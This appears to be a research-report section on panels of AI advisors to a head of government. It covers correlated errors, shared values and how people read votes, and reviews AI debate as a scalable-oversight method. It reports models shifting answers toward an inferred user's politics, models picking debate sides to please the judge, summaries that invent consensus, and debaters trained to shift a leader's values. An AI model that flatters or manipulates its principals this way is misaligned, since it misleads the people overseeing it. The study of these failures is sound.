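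| Study | Systems | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | Three models, three developers | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Nine models, seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Ten downloadable models | about 0.21 | 3.5 |

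The second row applies the correlation between four model families to a panel of ten. The formula gives the effective number for Spiro and the correlation in the last row. The tasks differ too much to rank the panels, but each panel's effective number is far below its number of members.

If the developer's name is a poor guide, a buyer needs another sign that two systems will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such a sign in models' ordinary answers. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. It saves more when the texts share patterns. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they checked whether this measure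 predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

Pairs with less shared structure had fewer failures in common on all ten tests, after Tieman and Markou accounted for ability and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22. Shared failure in excess of chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared failures, so two advisors whose briefings differ may still make the same mistakes. The researchers did not test whether choosing advisors by their measure makes a panel more accurate.

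### Whether hard questions explain it

Nikhil Garg, who worked on the leaderboard study, later co-wrote a critique of such measurements. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that models can agree "too much" only relative to some baseline for independence. The simplest baseline uses accuracy alone. If two independent models are each right 70% of the time, both should be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results should match on 58%. But suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has a 40% chance on each of the other questions. Each model is still right 70% of the time and neither influences the other, but their results match on 76% of questions.

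When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails on the same questions, those questions look hard, and the shared failure disappears from the results. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated until the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They concluded that some shared failure was real on the leaderboard with more varied models, because models clustered by family and developer, but they could not tell whether it was real on the other leaderboard.

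Kohli partly avoids this problem by measuring difficulty through disagreement among people. By that measure, difficulty explained 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and no more than about a third on any dataset with a finer scale. Hard questions therefore probably don't account for the whole shortfall.

Engineers faced the same problem 40 years ago. To make critical software safer, they proposed having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed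 together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. This was far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Programmers who had shared no code had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Knight and Leveson's result helps show how the argument about baselines applies to a leader. If all five advisors misjudge a bill because the question is hard, she is misled as badly as if they had copied one another. The cause matters when she decides what to do next, because replacing one advisor might fix a blind spot that comes from shared training but will not make a hard question easier.

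### Why separate developers build similar systems

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the same gaps can affect all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this mathematically. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an unusual type of border crisis, and the training data contain 1,000 cases. The chance that the data include no such crisis is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If ten developers use the same data, the chance that none of their systems was trained on an example is still 37%, and adding more developers who use that data doesn't reduce it. With ten separate datasets, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

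Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer, may add to the similarity. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after this training, and the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. These correlations are between repeated runs of a single model, so they show that preference training makes a model's own answers more uniform, but not whether it makes rival developers' models more similar.

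Developers also train models on one another's output. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the ancestry of four unusually well-documented models through papers, code and dataset descriptions. They verified more than 1,000 dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long. For each model, between 75% and 82% of the dependencies came from outside the organisation that built it, most often from OpenAI and from Qwen, a family of Chinese models. According to its paper, DR Tulu, an American research model, was trained on data generated by OpenAI's models, but some of the data trace back to Claude. A Qwen model graded answers during part of the training of Olmo 3, another American research model.

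Some of these links surprised the developers. The count is a minimum because it includes only what developers have published, and the makers of the leading commercial systems publish far less. A government that bought Olmo 3 and a Qwen model as independent American and Chinese advisors would get two systems, one of which had helped to train the other.

### Whether they share values as well as errors

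AI advisors that make the same factual errors may not share the same values. Factual errors can be checked against the right answer, but value leanings matter here when they depart from the leader's own priorities, and there is no reference list of those to check against. Two advisors could misread the same crime figures yet weigh liberty very differently, or they could read the figures correctly and both give liberty less weight than the leader does. The second case poses the greater risk of preference capture, because preference capture does not depend on false claims.

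Studies have produced conflicting results on how similar models' values are. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models chose between actions that expressed different values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. How often each model favoured each value correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the correlations between pairs of people in a group of 47 Americans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

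The models look almost uniform compared with people partly for statistical reasons. Each person answered just over 100 questions and each model answered thousands, so the human profiles contain more noise. Averages over thousands of choices can also hide disagreement about particular cases. The models' average profile matched the human average at 0.99, which suggests that they have roughly the priorities of an average person and that few would share a leader's unusual priorities.

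Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked specifically for disagreement and found much more of it. They wrote over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's favoured efficiency. Both findings can be true, since models with the same average priorities may still disagree on hard trade-offs. Decisions about surveillance or war involve such trade-offs, so this second finding is the better evidence for a panel.

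Disagreement among advisors helps less if they all differ from the leader in the same direction. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its scores varied far more between scenarios. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found consistent differences between developers' models, but most gave liberal moral concerns more weight than American adults do, and more capable models differed more from the public. A conservative leader's goals could therefore fall outside the convex hull of such a panel's goals, and the theoretical guarantees would not cover her.

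Models from different developers can also leave out the same options. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier test of foreign policy advice, found that some models recommended escalation much more than others. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal. The models were playing leaders, not advising them, but if they advised the same way, a president could consult all three and never hear the case for backing down.

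These leanings also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but shifted right when the user appeared to be a conservative Republican. The rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, and the models that leaned furthest left by default shifted the most. Advisors that give different answers to a neutral tester may therefore give more similar answers when the prompt reveals that the user is the leader.

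One source of lasting difference between AI systems is the base model, the general-purpose model that developers then train further. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian (2026) studied ten reward models, which score answers during preference training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured language about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured language about communion, even after identical further training. Two advisors with different base models are therefore more likely to differ in their values than two that share one.

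### What a buyer could check

A government should ask each developer which base model its system uses and which other models generated, filtered or graded its training data, then ask the same about those models. The answers would reveal products built on the same base model. But answers that show no links are only weak evidence of independence, since Adhikesaven and colleagues found links that developers didn't know about.

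Officials could next test the systems on the government's own kind of question, using past forecasts and policy assessments that have known outcomes and that the systems are unlikely to have seen. They could then calculate how far the errors correlate. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled after about 200 items. Two advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.60 would count as 2/1.6, or 1.25, independent advisors. Officials should repeat the calculation with more than one baseline and include a varied set of other models for comparison, as Jo and colleagues recommend. They should also give extra weight to mistakes on easy questions, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) does, because independent systems would rarely make the same mistake on one.

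The systems' values need a separate test. Before she starts using the advisors, the leader could privately write down how she would settle a few dozen difficult trade-offs. Officials would then put the same cases to each system, first as an anonymous user and then as someone with her known views. If the systems disagree in the first round and agree in the second, she cannot count on them to differ when they know her views. If they all depart from her answers in the same direction, adding another system like them will not help. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to detect one developer's slant by comparing its model with a group of others, but the method cannot reveal a slant the whole group shares.

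Advisors might also coordinate with one another, and testing each system on its own would not reveal this. Developers update their systems often, so a government would have to repeat all these checks whenever either advisor changed.

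## How people read agreement and disagreement among AI advisors

A leader who consults a panel of five AI systems can see whether all of them, or only three or four, expect a surveillance programme to prevent attacks, but she can't see how correlated their errors are. How much the panel helps her depends on how she interprets their level of agreement. Experiments suggest that people trust unanimous panels too readily and don't know how to respond to divided ones.

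### Condorcet's theorem and the visible split

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about such votes in 1785. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is right. If each advisor is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows, approaching certainty. With five such advisors, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

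The theorem is about whether the majority is right, which the leader can't observe when she asks. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate what she does observe. They define a visible split as at least two advisors on each side, because a single advisor's error could explain a lone dissent. For *N* independent advisors, each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of a visible split is

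1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹(*Np* + *q*) − *p*ᴺ⁻¹(*Nq* + *p*).

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one advisor is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. For five advisors at 70%, these are 0.031 and 0.528, which leaves 0.441. So the panel will split three to two on about 44% of questions, even though every member is competent and independent.

| Vote of five independent advisors | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
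|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as one advisor consulted alone, because two votes on each side cancel out.

As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, but at different speeds. If each advisor is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, each extra advisor in a large panel multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by about *p* and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(*pq*). These factors are equal when *p* is 80%. Below that accuracy, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, but at 80% or above it never does. A split becomes more likely at six advisors if each is right 60% of the time, at 14 if each is right 70% of the time, and at 32 for 75%.

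The 4/5 boundary matters little for a panel of five, and a large panel can be split and still be right. It is more useful for a leader to know that disagreement is normal. If 20 advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisors would dissent on 61% of questions.

### What people do with the vote

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how 348 people used advice from several AIs. In the main experiment, 260 online workers each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction.

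The advisors were decision trees, simple programs that classify a case by checking its features one after another. The researchers chose trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, and had GPT-4o write a short explanation of each prediction.

Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. On the income task, those with three advisors finished at 73.7% and those with one at 70.6%. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three advisors and 64% with one. The number of advisors had no significant effect on the reoffending task, and five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

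The pattern of votes helps explain why. The table shows how often participants switched to the advice, or to the panel's majority view, after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | One advisor | Five advisors, 5–0 | Five advisors, 4–1 | Five advisors, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. Accuracy still rose on all three tasks after a 4–1 vote. After a 3–2 vote, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and confidence fell on two. Some participants said disagreement among the AIs confused them.

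Participants followed a 3–2 majority less often than they followed a single advisor, although Condorcet's model gives the two equal weight. This may have been partly sensible, because advisors tend to split on hard cases, where the majority is less reliable. But it suggests that a leader could be influenced less by several advisors than by one.

Participants who started with the right answer usually abandoned it when all three members of a panel were wrong. They kept it 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one member dissented from the wrong majority, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time, respectively.

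In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three-member panels human faces, names and a conversational tone. This did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, so people seem to respond more to the votes than to how human the voters appear.

These results come from short tasks with right answers and little at stake. Unlike a chatbot, the trees could not answer questions or adapt their arguments to the person. A head of government also has staff to examine a disputed forecast, so a 3–2 vote might be more useful to her than it was to an online worker.

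### What a second opinion adds

Earlier research on second opinions was less encouraging. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first two experiments, which had 428 and 516 participants, most also saw a second opinion on every review.

The second opinions made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers but also less likely to accept its right ones. Overall accuracy did not improve in the first experiment, and it fell in two of the four conditions with second opinions in the second experiment. Attributing the second opinion to another AI rather than another worker made little difference. Disagreement reduced reliance on the AI whether or not the AI was right, while agreement did not increase it.

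The low quality of the second opinions was part of the problem. In one condition, they matched the AI on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, they could have been right on at most 55%, and a leader would want a more accurate second advisor.

In the third experiment, 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

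Tsuchiya and Baba found that a third advisor can help where a second did not. Three advisors always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, so the leader isn't left with a tie as when two disagree. They also found that agreement among advisors can increase people's reliance on them, at least when it is unanimous and people have already committed to their own answer.

### False unanimity

Correlated advisors are unanimous more often than independent ones, but their unanimity is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose five advisors are each right 70% of the time. On 40% of questions, something in their shared training makes them all give the same answer, and on the rest they err independently. Their error correlation is then 0.4, close to the average Kohli found among nine commercial models. The panel is unanimous on 50% of questions, compared with 17% for fully independent advisors,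 and its unanimous answers are right 76% of the time, compared with 99%.

In this example, a 4–1 vote is still right 93% of the time, which makes it better evidence than a unanimous vote, because the dissent proves that the advisors weren't all repeating a shared answer. Real correlation is less all-or-nothing, so a split vote may not be better evidence in practice. But people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment followed unanimous panels most readily. A leader who does the same with correlated advisors will be most confident in unanimous advice, even when it gives her the least protection.

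Simulations by Sasahara and colleagues show the same effect in larger panels. If 14 independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. With moderate correlation this rises to one in 2,000, and with strong correlation to one in 66. Strong correlation also reduced the share of questions with a visible split from 95% to 63%.

Officials can check whether advisors are independent by counting how often they split. Five independent advisors, each with 70% accuracy, should split three to two on about 44% of questions. If they split far less often, they are probably making the same mistakes, although easy questions or unequal advisors could also explain it. Officials don't need to know the right answer to each question to use this check, but they do need a good estimate of the advisors' accuracy.

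### When no majority is correct

Condorcet's theorem does not apply to questions of value. Suppose five advisors agree that the surveillance bill would gain 6 units of security and lose 8 of liberty, but weight security at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Signing is worthwhile only at weights above 0.57, so the panel votes three to two to sign. The head of government's original weight was 0.5, at which she should refuse. Consulting a hundred more advisors would teach her more about the range of weights that AI systems have, but would not show her what her own weight should be.

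A panel's agreement may influence a leader's values. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents that shared an opinion. The agents gave the same arguments however many of them there were. When the agents disagreed with the participants, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' opinion on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one, perhaps because some participants resisted the pressure.

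The pressure to conform grew with the number of agents, but participants did not seem to treat the agents' agreement as evidence. One participant compared the experience to "mean girls but with AI". When the agents shared the participant's opinion, five agents made that opinion more extreme than three did, though not significantly more than one did. An agreeable panel may therefore be a greater risk to a leader than a hostile one, because she has less reason to resist it.

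Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, directly compared questions of fact and value in an experiment where 127 people held four rounds of group chat with three GPT-4o agents. When all three agents disagreed with a participant, opinions changed quickly on factual questions, but the changes on value questions were smaller and less consistent. This is mildly reassuring about preference capture, although the experiment lasted only half an hour.

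In one condition, two agents that had supported the participant switched sides in the later rounds. On factual questions, participants' confidence rose late and stayed high, even though the switches were not new evidence. Some participants became suspicious of the unexplained switches. A leader who watches her advisors gradually converge could also mistake their agreement for new evidence, so each advisor should answer before seeing the others' answers.

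### Showing a panel's answers to a leader

Leaders had trouble with divided advice long before AI advisors. In spring 2011, American intelligence officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that the question came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings with President Barack Obama. Estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and Obama said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading.

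In an interview for KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman said that by calling the odds a coin flip, Obama gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama settled on even odds and quotes Obama's complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

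Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving the leader a single estimate, along with how far new information might move it. This suits factual questions, and knowing how much the estimate might change helps her decide whether to wait. With AI advisors, officials should base the estimate on how often the panel has been right after similar votes, rather than on an average of the advisors' own probabilities.

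If another AI combines the answers, the leader is again relying on one advisor, which may also hide real disagreement. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026), 33 people read two summaries of a deadlock between AI agents. On average, they rated their trust in the summary that reported the deadlock at 3.27 out of 5, and in the one that invented a compromise at 2.45. Yet two-thirds found the summaries from the system that invented the compromise more fluent and diplomatic. A leader who is short of time may prefer the more fluent version unless she can also see the original answers.

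Sasahara and colleagues propose testing several formats for presenting the advice, including separate verdicts, verdicts with the vote margin and estimated confidence, and a combined answer with access to the full panel. They would keep a minority's warning of serious danger visible in every format. They argue that an AI should not decide alone whether a question has a right answer. Lee and Lee suggest showing whether the advisors share tools or sources, which would reveal when four apparently separate opinions rest on one report.

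For the surveillance bill, the head of government could first write down her own view. She could then read a one-page summary of the advisors' separate estimates of the gain in security and the loss of liberty, their past accuracy on such estimates, and the best argument from any dissenter. The summary would present the bill as worthwhile only if a unit of security matters to her at least a third more than a unit of liberty, and would leave that judgment to her instead of reporting a vote on whether to sign.

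## Debate between AI advisors

A leader can learn from a vote among AI advisors that they disagree, but not which of them has the better reasons. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who decides between them. Researchers devised debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and a leader who can't check her advisor's work is in much the same position. Experiments suggest that debate helps people keep true beliefs and sometimes corrects false ones, but it does much less to protect their values.

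### How a debate works

A debate starts with a question that has two competing answers, such as whether to sign a surveillance bill. An organiser assigns one answer to each of two AIs. Both make an opening case, then attack each other's claims and defend their own in later rounds. In some versions, the judge can question either side between rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, usually three, the judge picks the answer she finds better supported. When developers use debates for training, the winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

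Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. The judge can question the AI but hears no opponent.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate mainly as a training method. Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Once trained, a system can answer questions without debating. A leader could buy an advisor trained this way, or she could have two advisors debate in front of her before each major decision. The experiments with human judges resemble the second use. If her verdicts then became training data, the systems would learn what persuades her in particular.

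### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate has now narrowed to a point the judge can check, so she doesn't have to compare everything about the two places. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an honest opponent needs to find only one bad step in a false argument.

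The same idea lets a leader check claims too large for her to examine in full. Suppose a ministry reports that a surveillance programme produced useful leads in 300 of 1,024 cases. The AI defending this figure must say how many of the 300 are in the first 512 cases and how many are in the rest. If the total is false, at least one of these two numbers is false, and the opposing AI picks a false one for the defender to split again. After ten halvings, the dispute concerns a single case, and the leader can read its file.

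Irving and colleagues used a similar argument about counting prime numbers. They also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need limited memory but may take an enormous amount of time. With only one AI, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers come with a short, checkable proof.

The halving method fails if the opponent knows that the total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* how this happened when people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a few false steps that neither side could find. Suppose a huge number is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest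 debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. The judge hears one side call the argument sound and the other say it contains a mistake somewhere, but she might hear the same thing if the argument were sound. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Theorists have since found partial solutions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check.

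*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by giving the two AIs different jobs. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first AI wins only if it shows that a particular estimate is too high or too low. If neither AI can find a flaw, the second wins, so an obfuscated argument fails.

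An honest AI with a correct argument can also lose, because it can count on winning only if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not overturn its conclusion. (The first version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.) A true intelligence warning that depends on a long chain of uncertain inferences could therefore lose such a debate. All these theorems assume that the judge gets the last, simple question right, an assumption that only experiments with people can test.

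### What happens when people judge

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as one about how well cloth masks block viruses compared with surgical masks. The right answers came from scientific papers. Each participant gave an initial answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

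| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not statistically significant. Much of the difference came from harmful reversals, in which a judge who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, the rates did not differ significantly.

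Debate showed no clear advantage over consultancy in correcting firm mistakes. Judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer changed it in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for heads of government, who often hold firm views before they ask for advice.

The consultancy results also show that an agreeable advisor can do harm. Judges whose first answer was wrong ended up right only 19% of the time when the consultant backed that answer, compared with 75% when the consultant correctly disagreed.

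The comparison is somewhat unfair to single advisors, because a real one should be right more than half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges reached the right final answer in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. At those rates, a single advisor who was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate's final accuracy of 70.1%. Debate is therefore most useful when an advisor may be wrong or dishonest. A leader with a very accurate and honest advisor might learn less from a debate than from listening to the advisor.

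*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that divided 507 people among five procedures. Each participant received only one case, so earlier debates could not influence later judgments. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants in each procedure began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

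Judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above guessing. In another condition, judges assessed a related claim that the debate had not covered and were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

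Combining the judges' individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first brought no further gain. A leader could likewise have several officials read the same debate and vote separately on the disputed facts.

A busy leader might prefer to let another AI judge the debate, but the evidence on AI judges is mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge missing information, and earlier experiments support this. A head of government who hasn't read the hundreds of intelligence reports behind a proposal is missing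 that kind of information.

Unlike a leader, these judges had little at stake, and the debaters knew nothing about them. A leader's views are public, and her advisors may have years of her messages. Rahman and colleagues tested whether knowing the judge matters, using AI judges that imitated their participants. The AI judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters knew their profiles and 77.3% accurate when they didn't, so tailoring did no visible harm on factual questions. The larger difference is that every question in both experiments had a right answer, while preference capture changes what a leader wants.

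### Debating the surveillance bill

Suppose the head of government still gives security and liberty equal weight when two AIs debate her surveillance bill. The AI in favour says the bill would improve security by 9 units, because a pilot programme stopped nine attacks. The opposing AI produces police files showing that informants had already exposed three of them. After reading the files, she lowers the figure to 6 and refuses to sign. A single advisor in favour of the bill might never have mentioned the files.

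Once the figures are settled, the AI arguing in favour can win only by changing how much the leader cares about each outcome. It may argue that a state's first duty is to keep its citizens alive, so a unit of security should count for at least a third more than a unit of liberty. The opposing AI can give reasons against this but has no evidence that proves it false.

| Claim in favour of the bill | What the opponent can do |
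|---|---|
| The pilot programme stopped nine attacks | Refute it with the police files |
| Most citizens support the bill | Test it against polls, though she must still decide how much public support matters |
| You have always put security first | Refute it with the record of her earlier decisions |
| Security should count for a third more than liberty | Show that the decision depends on this, and give reasons against it |

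Rewarding debaters for winning creates a problem for the last claim. A debater trained to win earns as much by moving the leader's weight on security from 0.50 to 0.58 as by correcting a false figure. Its opponent earns as much by preventing that shift, so the two pressures may cancel out if the debaters are evenly matched. But the leader would still hear skilled attempts to change her values before every major decision, and she would be protected only while the attempts in each direction stayed equally strong.

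A safer arrangement would have the AIs debate only how many attacks the programme stopped and how many innocent people it would expose to surveillance. The leader would then apply weights she had written down before the debate. The AI opposing the bill could still say that the case for it relied on a value judgement, but neither AI would be rewarded for changing her mind about that judgement. The reason to expect this to be safer is how the procedure rewards debaters, and the experiments above did not test it. The arrangement would not help a leader whose values had drifted before she wrote down her weights.

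Debate would also not remove every influence on the values of the leader who judges it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when a debate leads to the right verdict, the debaters choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. Those choices may still influence the judge's values.

### Debates without a right answer

Irving and colleagues themselves noted that someone could believe debate works for identifying pictures of cats and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. The most relevant experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers first recorded which answer each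 model gave consistently. They then described a judge with opposing views to the model and asked which side it wanted to defend.

The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Two advisors who know a leader's views may therefore both argue for what she already believes. Assigning sides prevents this, which is a good reason to depart from the original proposal.

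The real judge was another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. It usually favoured the same answer to a question whoever argued for it, and its verdicts on each question agreed about 85% of the time across debates and 78% across consultancies. This is weak evidence that hearing both sides keeps a judge closer to its usual values than hearing one side does. The comparison is the closest these experiments come to measuring protection from preference capture, but it covers only an AI's verdicts after short exchanges. A person who hears debates for two years may respond quite differently.

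Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose replacing debate with compromise in an "automated parliament", where AI delegates represent moral theories, amend one another's answers and score the results. The user's confidence in each theory determines how much its scores count. A leader could assign one delegate to security and another to liberty, and set their weights in advance. This would make her priorities explicit but would not stop them from changing before she next set the weights. The researchers tested only the scoring step, on 20 questions, so the idea remains largely untried.

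### Where debates go wrong

Debaters need to be about equally skilled. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger AI might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates, even though each model argued both sides of every question. If a leader assigned security to o3 and liberty to a weaker model, the debate would favor security while appearing fair to her. Having the models swap sides and debate again would expose much of this imbalance, but would also double her reading.

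Equal skill doesn't help when both debaters accept the same false premise, and systems from different developers share many errors. If both AIs assume that all nine plots were genuine, neither will ask whether an informant invented one. Irving and colleagues raised a related worry about premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. An honest AI's argument may fail to persuade the judge if it relies on such a premise, and its opponent has no reason to help defend the premise.

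A judge may also reward style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective mystery and choose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique (extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge), while the other side's text stayed the same. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

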